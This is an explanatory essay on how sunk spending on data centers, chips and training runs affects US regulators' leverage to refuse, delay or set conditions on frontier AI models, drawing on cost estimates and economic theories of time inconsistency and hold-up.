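# Sunk compute investment and the power of regulators to refuse or condition frontier AI

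## What is built before any government decides, and why might that matter?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google create these models in training runs, computations that use very large numbers of specialized chips. A training run produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A company can copy the weights and run them to answer questions, write software or do research, which is called inference. Training takes far more hardware than running one copy. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a frontier training run uses 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on only a few.

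A government makes a licensing decision when it allows, refuses or sets conditions on the training, internal use or release of a frontier AI model. In the United States, by the time a federal official examines a finished model, the developer and its partners have usually bought land, signed power contracts, put up buildings, filled them with chips and paid for the training run. Much of that money is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover whatever the official decides. Some writers on AI governance fear that spending the money first weakens regulatory leverage, meaning a regulator's practical ability to refuse, or to win conditions by credibly threatening to refuse.

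### The order of the commitments

A data center large enough for frontier training first needs a site, a supply of power and contracts for both. Public authority is strongest at this stage, when zoning boards, utility regulators and environmental agencies can delay or reject a project. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in July 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of data center projects in two years. Climate and Community, a progressive climate-policy group, counts $156 billion across 48 projects for 2025 alone. Both totals combine blocked and delayed projects, so neither shows how often a refusal was permanent.

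Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, think refusals hold up mainly against speculative, early-stage proposals, while well-financed projects get through. In their example, officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build. The township had voted no before construction began, so the developers won through their capacity to litigate, not because a building was already standing. Wealth and sunk cost are easy to confuse here because the firms that have spent the most usually have the most left to spend.

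The buildings go up next, under construction and environmental permits, and then the chips are installed. The law firm A&O Shearman counts export controls and foreign investment review among the most consequential rules for the data center industry. Those rules chiefly concern foreign buyers and foreign money, and do not ordinarily give officials a say over which model an American company trains at an American site. Local permits do not give them that say either. A county can reject a building over noise, water or electricity prices, but it has no authority over what the models trained there will learn to do, and one building may serve many models in its lifetime.

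A developer needs nobody's permission for the training run itself. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments until recently learned of a new model only when the company announced it or chose to notify them. The paper proposes requiring companies to notify governments before each frontier training run. The burden would be light, since only a few companies can carry out such a run, and only once or twice a year.

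Internal use comes next. The company's own staff and software can start working with the weights as soon as they exist, before any outsider has seen the model. Barnett worries about this stage in particular because a model that can automate AI research could speed up the development of its successors without being released publicly.

Federal officials get involved shortly before release, at the developer's invitation. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability in cyberattack and defense. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also ask for a ruling on a model still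 under development, but don't have to. Under Section 3(c), that part of the order may not be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model.

As of the first week of December 2026, Congress had still passed no licensing statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposed bills that would let federal officials block a dangerous model, one of which would require approval before release. The newest federal step is a set of voluntary pledges. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

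State AI laws work by disclosure. California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026). An earlier California bill would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had revived that requirement.

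Officials still have some power. A legal analysis on Mondaq, which carries law firm commentary, suggests that participation in the federal review may prove "closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. Hashim and colleagues go further, writing that compulsory approval would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Outsiders have had trouble judging these claims. Officials finalized the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that they had still not published it. Agencies also keep whatever powers other statutes give them. Ten days after the June order, the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, two models that Anthropic had already finished.

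Public authorities have firm legal power over the building, on grounds unrelated to the model, but less control over the model itself. They can influence it through disclosure rules, informal pressure and powers borrowed from other fields of law, but most of these apply only after the developer has paid for nearly everything.

### Two claims about what the spending does

The strongest form of the worry, called the lock-in claim here, is that each commitment a developer makes before a decision increases the losses that refusal would cause, so regulators refuse less often. Even a regulator who ignores past spending and looks only at what will happen next has more reason to approve once the asset exists. The claim therefore doesn't depend on the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project merely because one has already paid for part of it.

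An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a data center and the model trained in it cost $80 billion to produce and will be worth $100 billion in use. Their salvage value, what they are worth in their best other use if permission never comes, is $20 billion, and using the model would impose an expected harm of $50 billion on other people. Before any money is spent, refusal gives up a net gain of $20 billion to avoid $50 billion of harm, so a regulator who weighs the two refuses. Once the $80 billion is spent, refusal cuts the value of the assets from $100 billion to $20 billion. The same regulator, with the same values and evidence of danger, now approves, because refusal would give up $80 billion to avoid $50 billion of harm.

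The regulator's answer can change before the project is finished. If salvage value grows in proportion to spending, the answer changes once the developer has spent $40 billion, possibly before the training run has started. At that point, finishing would cost another $40 billion and yield $100 billion, a gain of $60 billion, while selling up would yield $10 billion. The $50 billion difference equals the harm.

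The rival claim, which starts from the same $80 billion, is that a developer has more to lose from a refusal once it has invested, and so will accept more to avoid one. Before it spends, it will accept a condition that costs up to $20 billion, because above that it does better to drop the project. Afterwards it will accept any condition that costs less than $80 billion. Economists call it hold-up when a party gets worse terms because it has already made an investment it cannot withdraw. A rule on release is also harder to avoid by moving, because it depends on where the customers are. A company can build its next data center abroad, but it still has to meet American rules to sell to Americans.

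Both claims are true of the project in the example. Which one determines the outcome depends on whether the regulator's threat to refuse is credible, meaning that the regulator would still want to carry it out when the time came. If the expected harm is $50 billion, the threat is not credible, and a developer that understands this can reject a safety condition costing $30 billion and wait for approval without it. If the expected harm is $90 billion, refusal is the regulator's better choice even after construction, so the developer has a strong reason to avoid refusal by paying for conditions that reduce the harm.

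The example also assumes that the regulator counts the developer's loss as a loss to the public, and a critic of the lock-in claim should challenge that assumption. An official whose statute confines her to questions of safety has no reason to weigh the developer's loss. Past spending can affect her decisions only indirectly, through legislators, courts or a president who does count the loss.

### Refusing, conditioning, delaying and withdrawing

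A regulator with doubts about a project can, among other things, refuse it or impose conditions on it, and prior spending affects these choices differently. Refusal denies permission before use begins and leaves the developer with the salvage value. Conditions allow use subject to obligations, such as outside testing, limits on who may have access, or monitoring of what users do, so the developer keeps most of what it built. Evidence that regulators rarely refuse finished projects would therefore not show that those projects escape regulation, because regulators may have imposed conditions instead.

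An official can impose a delay simply by not deciding. Delay hurts a company whose lead over its rivals shrinks each month while it keeps paying interest on its loans. The administration considered a 90-day review window before settling on 30 days, according to the Mondaq analysis. Still, a delay costs the company less than the size of its data center would suggest, because the chips can run older models in the meantime.

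Withdrawal means revoking permission or cutting off access after use has begun. Customers then bear losses too, including those who have built products on the model. AI models are also physically hard to withdraw. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem, because training scatters many copies across many chips and the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer has published the weights, a government cannot take the model back from the people who downloaded it. Refusing permission after training leaves the same problem, because the model exists whether or not anyone may sell it. Barnett would therefore place the main restriction on the training run, when a government can still prevent a dangerous model from existing.

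### Who has made the lock-in claim about AI

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that predates the frontier AI industry. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this dilemma to AI. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, and he recommended governance that adapts as evidence comes in.

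Several recent works apply this idea to AI infrastructure. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an expert assessment, describes how long-lived and expensive physical assets create inertia. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) concludes that governments should evaluate such arrangements before investment commitments and other dependencies become hard to reverse. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, suspects that governments would rescue the data centers if investors lost faith, because generative AI suits a state that wants surveillance. This mechanism is different because the state wants the asset for itself. Senator Bernie Sanders took up the worry in December 2025, when, as Reason magazine reported, he urged Washington to halt data center construction nationwide to "give democracy a chance to catch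 up".

Barnett comes closest to making the claim about AI regulators. He lists developments that could make restraint politically difficult, including large investments that assume continued progress (such as the current data center buildout), society's growing dependence on AI, and lobbying by the companies. But he does not treat money as the main obstacle. He grades company influence as reversible and societal dependence as difficult to reverse, and reserves "almost impossible" for technical developments such as algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He also expects restraint to cost less if governments let existing models keep running. His argument is conceptual, with no cases or measurements of regulators' behavior, and he does not consider whether spending exposes a developer to tougher terms.

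Data & Society (2026), a research institute, attributes almost all US economic growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in data centers. People might cite this as evidence for the lock-in claim, but it supports a slightly different one. A government in that position has a motive to keep the industry happy because it would fear losing the next round of building. A later refusal cannot undo the growth that past construction has already added, so the pressure comes from money the companies have not yet spent.

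A direct test would compare decisions on similar models whose developers had spent different amounts beforehand. None of these works attempts one, and governments have ruled on too few models for the comparison to mean much. Formal theory has not settled the question either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between the producer of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it, in which the safety rule is set first and everyone invests afterwards. American developers invest before the rule is set, and regulators have far more experience of that order with reactors, dams and pipelines than with AI.

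## How much of the money is lost if permission is refused?

In the invented example, refusal left the developer with $20 billion of the $80 billion it had spent. Real figures suggest a much smaller loss when a government refuses one model, because most of the money buys buildings and chips that can run a different one. The loss could be far larger if a government refused a whole class of models, since many owners would be looking for other uses for the same kind of equipment at once.

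### What companies have spent and what they have promised

In August 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's forecast that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, would have about $785 billion of capital spending that year (Lichtenberg, *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, 2026). By December 1 Moody's had raised the figure to $800 billion and expected more than $1 trillion in 2027 (the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元*, 2026). The six companies took in $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, so they cannot pay for all of this spending out of what they earn.

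Other counts differ because they cover different companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce of $957 billion in 2026 for nine companies, four of them Chinese. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, of which they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. All these totals include ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, warehouses, so they overstate what the companies have put into frontier AI.

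The companies have also signed contracts for much more than they have spent. Moody's counts $2.8 trillion of commitments that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle keep off their balance sheets, up from $350 billion in 2023. 杨's *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍* breaks the total down into more than $1 trillion of leases on unfinished data centers, $1.57 trillion of agreements to buy goods and services, and $137 billion of guarantees. Moody's cautions that some of these commitments will never require payment. Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026), a guide for investors, uses the companies' latest filings to put the leases alone at about $1.3 trillion. That figure is the undiscounted sum of future rent, and some of Meta's leases will not start until 2036.

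Model developers have made similar promises on much smaller revenues. Reports on Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, give different totals for its commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a headline figure of $441 billion, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the ceiling at $567 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) arrives at roughly $800 billion. These totals evidently cover different things. Even the lowest is more than three times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Anthropic has to keep paying for computing while its customers can leave at any time.

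A company that has signed such a contract owes the money whatever a regulator decides, so its cost is already sunk. The cost may not be sunk for the country as a whole, because if the landlord has not yet built the hall, nobody has used up the steel, chips or labor, and the rent would only move money from tenant to landlord. A regulator adding up everyone's losses should therefore leave out most of the $1.3 trillion.

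### What one model costs

A single training run costs little compared with these sums. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts training programs for the 2026 class of frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars each. It cites modeling by the research group Epoch AI, in which the cost of the final run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The modeled cost covers energy and amortized hardware, so it includes the cost of the chips only for the part of their working life that the run uses up, and the developer still has the chips afterwards.

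The final run is only the last step, after a developer has tested ideas at small scale, generated artificial training data and trained models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but detailed accounts of smaller models also show final runs taking a minority of the computing. In the project documented in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), development took about 82% of the computing, so the whole project used about five times as much as the final run. For Moshi, an open speech model, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that final runs took between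 0.9% and 15.5% of the computing, depending on the component and the phase of training.

Spending on experiments produces knowledge as well as a model, so if a government refuses the model, the developer still knows which methods worked and can use them in the next one. Developers also regularly write off unreleased models by choice, as a normal part of the research budget. A refused model would be a familiar kind of loss, though a larger one if the company had meant to sell it.

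### What each asset is worth without the model

Chips are the largest capital cost of a data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion for a data center with one gigawatt of server power. Servers and other computing hardware account for $30 billion of that, and land, construction, cooling and electrical equipment account for the remaining $14 billion.

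The chips that trained one model can run another the next day, for the same company or for a competitor. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

How much a new customer would pay depends on the age of the chips. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains how a working chip can become worthless. Each generation does more computing per watt, so an operator short of electricity earns more by giving its power to new chips. Once an older chip such as Nvidia's H100 earns less than its electricity and cooling cost, nobody has a reason to run it.

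Rents for older chips recovered in 2026, though most observers had expected them to keep falling steeply. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that customers had booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. Barkr's index of used-chip prices, adjusted for the mix of chips sold, rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026. According to Hashrate Index, used A100s, the generation before the H100, sell for between $7,800 and $18,900. Buyers disagree about how long the equipment lasts. In the same quarter of 2025, Amazon shortened the lifetime it assumes for servers in its accounts and Meta lengthened its own.

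Both accounts can be right. Old chips keep their value while computing is scarce and lose it when electricity is the tighter limit, and Moody's expects shortages of both in 2027. But all of these prices come from a market where frontier developers are bidding for chips. They are a reasonable guide to what one company could recover if a government refused its model, but much less useful for estimating recovery under a rule that stopped every frontier developer at once, because that rule would remove many of the bidders.

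Depreciation also reduces the amount at stake over time. If chips last five years and lose value evenly, $30 billion of hardware loses $6 billion a year whether or not a regulator acts. A refusal three years after installation could therefore wipe out at most the remaining $12 billion. The exposure stays high only if the company keeps buying new chips.

Buildings last longer than chips, and a grid connection may be the easiest part of the site to sell. Lichtenberg reports Morgan Stanley's projection that American data centers will be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028, with waits of five to seven years for a connection in some regions. A finished data center with power would therefore find another tenant, unless the refusal had reduced demand for data centers generally.

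Leases and power contracts differ because they are debts as well as assets. A lease does not end when a government refuses a model unless the contract says so, and Sean advises investors to check the footnotes for such exceptions. Long-term power contracts often require the customer to pay for a minimum amount of electricity, even if it goes unused. A tenant can sublet the data hall or use it for other work, so it loses the difference between the rent it agreed to pay and the price it can now get, which may be nothing when space is scarce.

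Of what the money bought, the weights have the fewest other uses. If a refusal covers only release, the developer can still use the model inside the company, perhaps to write software or to produce training data for a smaller model that the rules allow. If the refusal also covers internal use, the developer can do little except store the weights, study them, or modify the model and apply again. It probably could not sell them abroad, because a government that finds a model too dangerous to release at home is unlikely to let it leave the country.

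### One gigawatt and one model

Suppose a developer owns a new site with one gigawatt of server power, which cost $44 billion, Epoch AI's figure, and trained its model on rented computers elsewhere. The final run cost $1 billion. If that was a fifth of the total, as in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the experiments cost another $4 billion, and the developer has spent $49 billion in all. The example assumes rented computers because, if the developer had trained on its own chips, the $44 billion would already include the cost of the run.

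A separate model by Epoch AI estimates that owning and running such a site costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $0.7 billion a month. The estimate spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment and adds interest, electricity, staff and taxes. The table uses these figures and values the weights at zero if the government permanently refuses permission.

| Government's decision | Lost on the model | Lost on the site | Total | Share of $49 billion |
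|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses this model only | $1–5 billion | $0–0.7 billion | $1–5.7 billion | 2–12% |
| Refuses all models above a threshold | $5 billion | $0–26.4 billion | $5–31.4 billion | 10–64% |
| Withholds permission for six months, then approves | $0 | $0–4.3 billion | $0–4.3 billion | 0–9% |

The low figure for the single model assumes that everything learned in the experiments goes into the next model and that the site switches to other work at once. The high figure assumes that the experiments are useless for anything else and that the site stands idle for a month. Either way the site keeps nearly all its value, so a regulator who refuses one model destroys little of what the developer has built.

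Regulators might set a threshold by training computation or measured ability and leave older and smaller models on sale. The $5 billion assumes that the experiments were useful only for models above the threshold, and the low total assumes that permitted models and other customers fill the whole site. The high total assumes that the developer has no other use for its training computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025, so training took about 60% of the two combined. Treating that share of the site as worthless gives $26.4 billion.

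That may overstate the loss, because developers would still train models below the line and the empty data halls would keep some value. But it also counts the other 40% at full value, even though idle chips from every developer would come onto the market. The mix has also probably moved toward serving customers since 2025, as demand for Anthropic's models grew. The true loss would depend mostly on how much of the demand for computing comes from models above the line, which the people drawing the line could estimate beforehand.

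In the six-month case, the high figure is half a year's cost of an idle site. On Epoch AI's model, it rises to $6.5 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $3.5 billion if it lasts seven. Switching the chips off would save only about $0.3 billion of electricity. Figures for newer hardware from Foxconn, which builds AI servers, lead to a similar result. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a yearly power bill of $1.3 billion and depreciation six times as large, or $3.9 billion over six months. A developer that ran its older models on the site in the meantime would lose much less.

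The cost of a gigawatt is disputed. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares an estimate of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein with Nvidia's $50–60 billion. The estimates differ partly because they assume different chips and partly because they define the gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's own figure drops to about $30 billion when the gigawatt covers the power of the whole facility, including cooling. The more a site costs, the smaller the share of the total that would be lost if one model were refused.

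The table leaves out profit. A successful model might have earned many times its training cost, and the developer would count those earnings as a loss. But the developer has not already spent that money, and would have lost the same earnings if the government had refused before training began.

### Who takes the loss

When a government refuses one model, the developer's shareholders bear almost all of the cost. A $5 billion loss would be less than 4% of Anthropic's cash on hand, but a smaller developer that had borrowed to train its only model could fail.

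A threshold rule would reach further, because developers rent much of their computing. Landlords lose nothing while their tenants pay, but if a tenant defaults, the landlord has to find a new one in a market that the same rule has weakened. Landlords are most exposed during construction because, as Sean explains, they receive no rent until they hand over a finished building with the power on. The largest technology companies would bear some of these losses through the $137 billion of guarantees.

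The landlords' lenders could also lose money. Moody's thinks most of the technology giants can carry more debt and expects more of the risk to pass to banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers. Many of these loans use the chips as collateral, and Chen, in *The Big AI State*, warns that asset values may collapse if the tenants' revenue suddenly stops. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* finds that lenders have no good reference for what used chips will sell for, and that most banks rely instead on a tenant or guarantor with a strong credit rating. That protects them if one tenant gets into trouble, but a rule covering all frontier models could weaken the tenants and the collateral at the same time, which is the risk banks are least able to price.

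Electric utilities may have built substations and lines for a single customer. If that customer closes the site or never uses the power, the utility's shareholders or its other customers have to cover the cost. Lichtenberg reports that on July 31, 2026, Virginia's State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion Energy to draw up a mandatory charge that makes large new customers contribute to the cost of the equipment that connects them. Where a developer has paid such a charge in advance, the developer bears the loss. Elsewhere, part of the cost of refusing a frontier model could fall on the utility's other customers, including households.

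## How does money already spent change the bargain between a developer and a regulator?

Some algebra generalizes the $80 billion example and shows when spending before a decision strengthens the developer and when it strengthens the regulator. Let B be the public benefit of using the model, including the developer's earnings, H the expected harm to other people, and K the cost of building the data center and the model. If the regulator never grants permission, the developer can recover a share s of the cost, for a salvage value of sK. The regulator in this model adds up everyone's gains and losses, weighing each dollar equally regardless of who holds it.

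### The same project before and after construction

Suppose a project has benefits B, harms H and cost K, and a share s of that cost can be recovered after construction. Before construction, approval yields B − H − K and refusal yields zero, so the regulator approves only if B − H exceeds K. After construction, approval yields B − H and refusal yields the salvage value sK, so the regulator approves if B − H exceeds sK. The second threshold is lower whenever some of the money can't be recovered.

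Suppose, for illustration, that B is $10 billion, K is $4 billion and s is 0.5. The regulator approves an unbuilt project if the expected harm is below $6 billion and a finished one if it is below $8 billion. If the expected harm is $7 billion, the net benefit is $3 billion. She refuses the project before it is built, because that benefit does not justify spending $4 billion, but approves it once it is built, because refusing would then save only $2 billion.

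The regulator's answer changes for any harm between B − K and B − sK. This band is (1 − s)K wide, which is the money that refusal would waste. When a government refuses a single model, the developer probably loses 2–12% of its outlay, as the one-gigawatt example showed, so s is at least 0.88 and the band shrinks from 2 to less than 0.5. A rule against every model above a threshold could push s as low as 0.36 and widen the band to about 2.6. The lock-in claim is much stronger for rules that cover the whole industry than for a decision about one model.

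A finished project is hard to refuse when it is worth a lot in its intended use and little in any other. Spending more does not by itself improve a developer's chances of approval. If the developer pays 6 for the same project and can still recover half, the salvage value rises to 3 and the regulator refuses at any harm above 7 instead of 8.

How much the developer will pay to meet conditions depends on its own earnings, R, which are part of B. If R is 6, the most it will pay rises from 2 (R − K) before building to 4 (R − sK) afterwards.

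The regulator can use the developer's extra willingness to accept conditions only if her threat to refuse is credible. At a harm of 9 the threat is credible, because approval without conditions yields 1 in total and refusal yields 2. Suppose a condition costs the developer 3 and cuts the harm from 9 to 4. Approval with the condition yields 3 in total, so the regulator prefers it to refusal. The developer accepts the condition because it keeps 3, compared with 2 after a refusal. Before construction it would have rejected the same condition, which would have turned a profit of 2 into a loss of 1. At a harm of 7 the threat is not credible, because approval without conditions yields 3 in total, so the developer can turn the condition down.

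| Expected harm | Decision before building | Decision after building | Most the developer will pay for conditions before building | Most it will pay after building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Approve | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Refuse | Approve | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | Refuse | Refuse | 2 | 4 |

The table assumes that the developer accepts costly conditions only to avoid a refusal. For moderate risks (between 6 and 8), the regulator loses the power to refuse or win conditions after construction. For grave risks (above 8), she can still refuse, and she can demand more costly conditions than she could before construction.

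Fines would change the middle row. Refusing a finished project destroys value, but a fine only moves money from the developer to the treasury, so a regulator who counts everyone's dollars equally loses nothing by imposing one. At a harm of 7, she could therefore credibly threaten to fine a developer that ignored a condition. The developer would rather pay any fine up to 4 than abandon the project. Fines can protect conditions, but they do not make the regulator willing to refuse a project she no longer wants to refuse.

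### Building first on purpose

A developer that can work this out has a reason to build before asking for approval. If the harm is 7, it expects approval, so it spends 4 to earn 6 and gains 2. Everyone else receives a benefit of 4 but suffers a harm of 7, a loss of 3, so society as a whole loses 1.

The regulator would have preferred that nobody build, which yields zero, and she could get that result by convincing the developer that she would refuse. But once the project is built, refusing raises the country's loss from 1 to 2, because the country has spent 4 and recovers only 2. The developer can see this too, so it does not believe her.

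Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which arises when the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account, and one of its examples is close to the AI case. A government does not want houses in a flood plain, but if people build there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People who understand this build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. If people had known that the government would never build levees, they would have stayed away.

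Kydland and Prescott's general argument covers two periods. The government sets a policy in each, and private people make their first choices based on the policy they expect in the second. Those choices are fixed by the time the second period arrives, so a government that then does what seems best ignores how people's expectations of its decision shaped them. Kydland and Prescott show that ignoring this effect is harmless only in special cases, such as when people's first choices do not respond to the expected policy. A developer's decision to build can respond. The officials in their account are neither shortsighted nor badly informed, and everyone agrees on the goal, so replacing a weak regulator with a wise one would not solve the problem if the wise one were still free to do what seemed best at each moment.

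A single house on a flood plain would not persuade anyone to build a levee, so each owner relies on the neighbors to build as well. One large AI developer, by contrast, may be able to change a regulator's decision about its own project. Under a rule for the whole industry, though, developers are in the same position as the homeowners. Each new data center adds to the cost of a general refusal and so protects the other developers, even without any agreement among them.

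Companies can also weaken a regulator's position by not investing. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer (1999) start from the fact that many environmental rules work only if firms first buy equipment that makes compliance cheaper. A firm may deliberately not buy the equipment, to force the regulator to abandon the rule. An AI developer could do the same with safety measures. Suppose a monitoring system would reduce expected harm by 3, and would cost 1 to design in from the start but 4 to add to a finished product. A regulator who weighs the developer's costs against the harm prevented would require the system at a cost of 1 but not at 4. The developer can therefore escape the requirement by spending on chips but not on monitoring.

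Gersbach and Glazer find that tradeable permits can overcome this problem, while a tax on emissions may not. With permits, there is an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government goes ahead with the regulation, even if no permits are traded. This remedy is hard to copy for AI because model risk has no agreed unit comparable to a ton of emissions.

Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, study a government that has announced a carbon tax but also listens to lobbyists or wants revenue. Once companies have invested, the government departs from the announced tax, and some of their assets become stranded, losing most of their value early. When companies foresee this, the only stable outcomes are no carbon tax and a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels. Which one occurs depends on the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil resources, while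 lobbying by energy firms makes no difference.

The AI project has a similar gap in the middle. A developer that foresees approval at a harm of 7 builds, and one that foresees a refusal at 9, or any condition costing more than 2, stays out. The regulator can therefore impose a condition costing between 2 and 4 only on a developer that misjudged the danger or how she would respond. Companies that expect a refusal rarely finish a project, so if governments seldom refuse finished projects, that could mean that regulators give way, or that their threats work so well that they rarely need to carry them out.

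One way around the problem is to regulate before the money is spent. In *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019), a press release from MCC, the Berlin climate institute where the three economists did this research, Steckel says that a tax on carbon-intensive investments would be less exposed to policy reversals than a tax on emissions. A company owes an investment tax while it can still decide not to build. The same reasoning favors deciding about AI before the training run, the stage that Barnett would restrict for other reasons.

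All three papers are theoretical, and none shows that AI developers build early to influence regulators. A company racing its competitors for customers would build early anyway, and in the United States it does not have to wait for approval.

### When the investor is the hostage

In Kydland and Prescott's other example, the government's freedom to change its mind leads to too little investment instead of too much. Once something has been invented, the public does best if everyone may copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would grant no patents. Inventors who expected this would invent less because they would lose their return, whereas people build too many houses in the flood plain because they expect the government to rescue them.

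Raymond Vernon, a scholar of multinational companies, set out a theory of foreign investment called the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a company considering a mine abroad can choose among countries, so the host government offers generous terms. Under the theory, once the company has sunk its money, it cannot take the mine elsewhere. The government then raises taxes and adds conditions, and may seize the mine.

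This happened often enough to worry investors. Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990) reports that between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up ownership. Those firms made up 4.4% of foreign-owned business in those countries by book value. Rich countries also changed the terms. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, when oil companies could not easily move their platforms.

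The theory of private contracts gives a way to measure how much an investor has at stake. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) describe a printing press whose owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would bring in $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. Subtracting both from the rent leaves $3,000, the quasi-rent, which is the value of an installed asset above its salvage value. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, so the first can cut the rent by almost $2,000 a day before the owner does better by switching. Without a second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

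The developer's quasi-rent is R − sK, or 4 in the example. A government that controls release has no local rival, but the developer may have other outlets, such as sales abroad or use inside the company. If its best alternative were worth 3 instead of the salvage value of 2, it would accept conditions costing up to 3 instead of 4. Klein and colleagues expect investors who fear this kind of hold-up to make less specialized investments. A developer that wanted to constrain a regulator would do the reverse and choose assets with no other use. Developers buy chips that can run any model, which is consistent with guarding against hold-up, but ordinary commercial caution would also explain it.

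Hold-up can also work against the public. In the printing example, the press's owner may threaten to withdraw it when the newspaper can't quickly find another. Klein and colleagues consider that threat credible even if carrying it out would break the contract. A developer whose model had become essential to hospitals or public agencies could similarly threaten to withdraw it if a regulator imposed new conditions.

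Crocker and Masten (1996) think the theory about printers and publishers also applies to public utilities, where communities buying services ran into the same problems as private firms. But the purpose of a government's demand matters. A host country that raises the tax on a copper mine still gets the copper, so it can threaten higher taxes without threatening to destroy anything. An AI regulator who refuses permission avoids the model's harms but also gives up its benefits. The obsolescing bargain is therefore a better reason to expect taxes, fees and costly conditions after construction than to expect refusals.

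The theory has a mixed record even outside AI. Eden and colleagues report much weaker support for it in manufacturing than in natural resources, especially in high-technology industries. Unlike a mining company, a manufacturer can keep a government dependent by promising a stream of new products and know-how. Foreign car makers in Mexico faced their hardest bargaining when they tried to enter the market, then gained power as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers. A frontier developer that releases a better model every few months looks more like these car makers than like a mining company.

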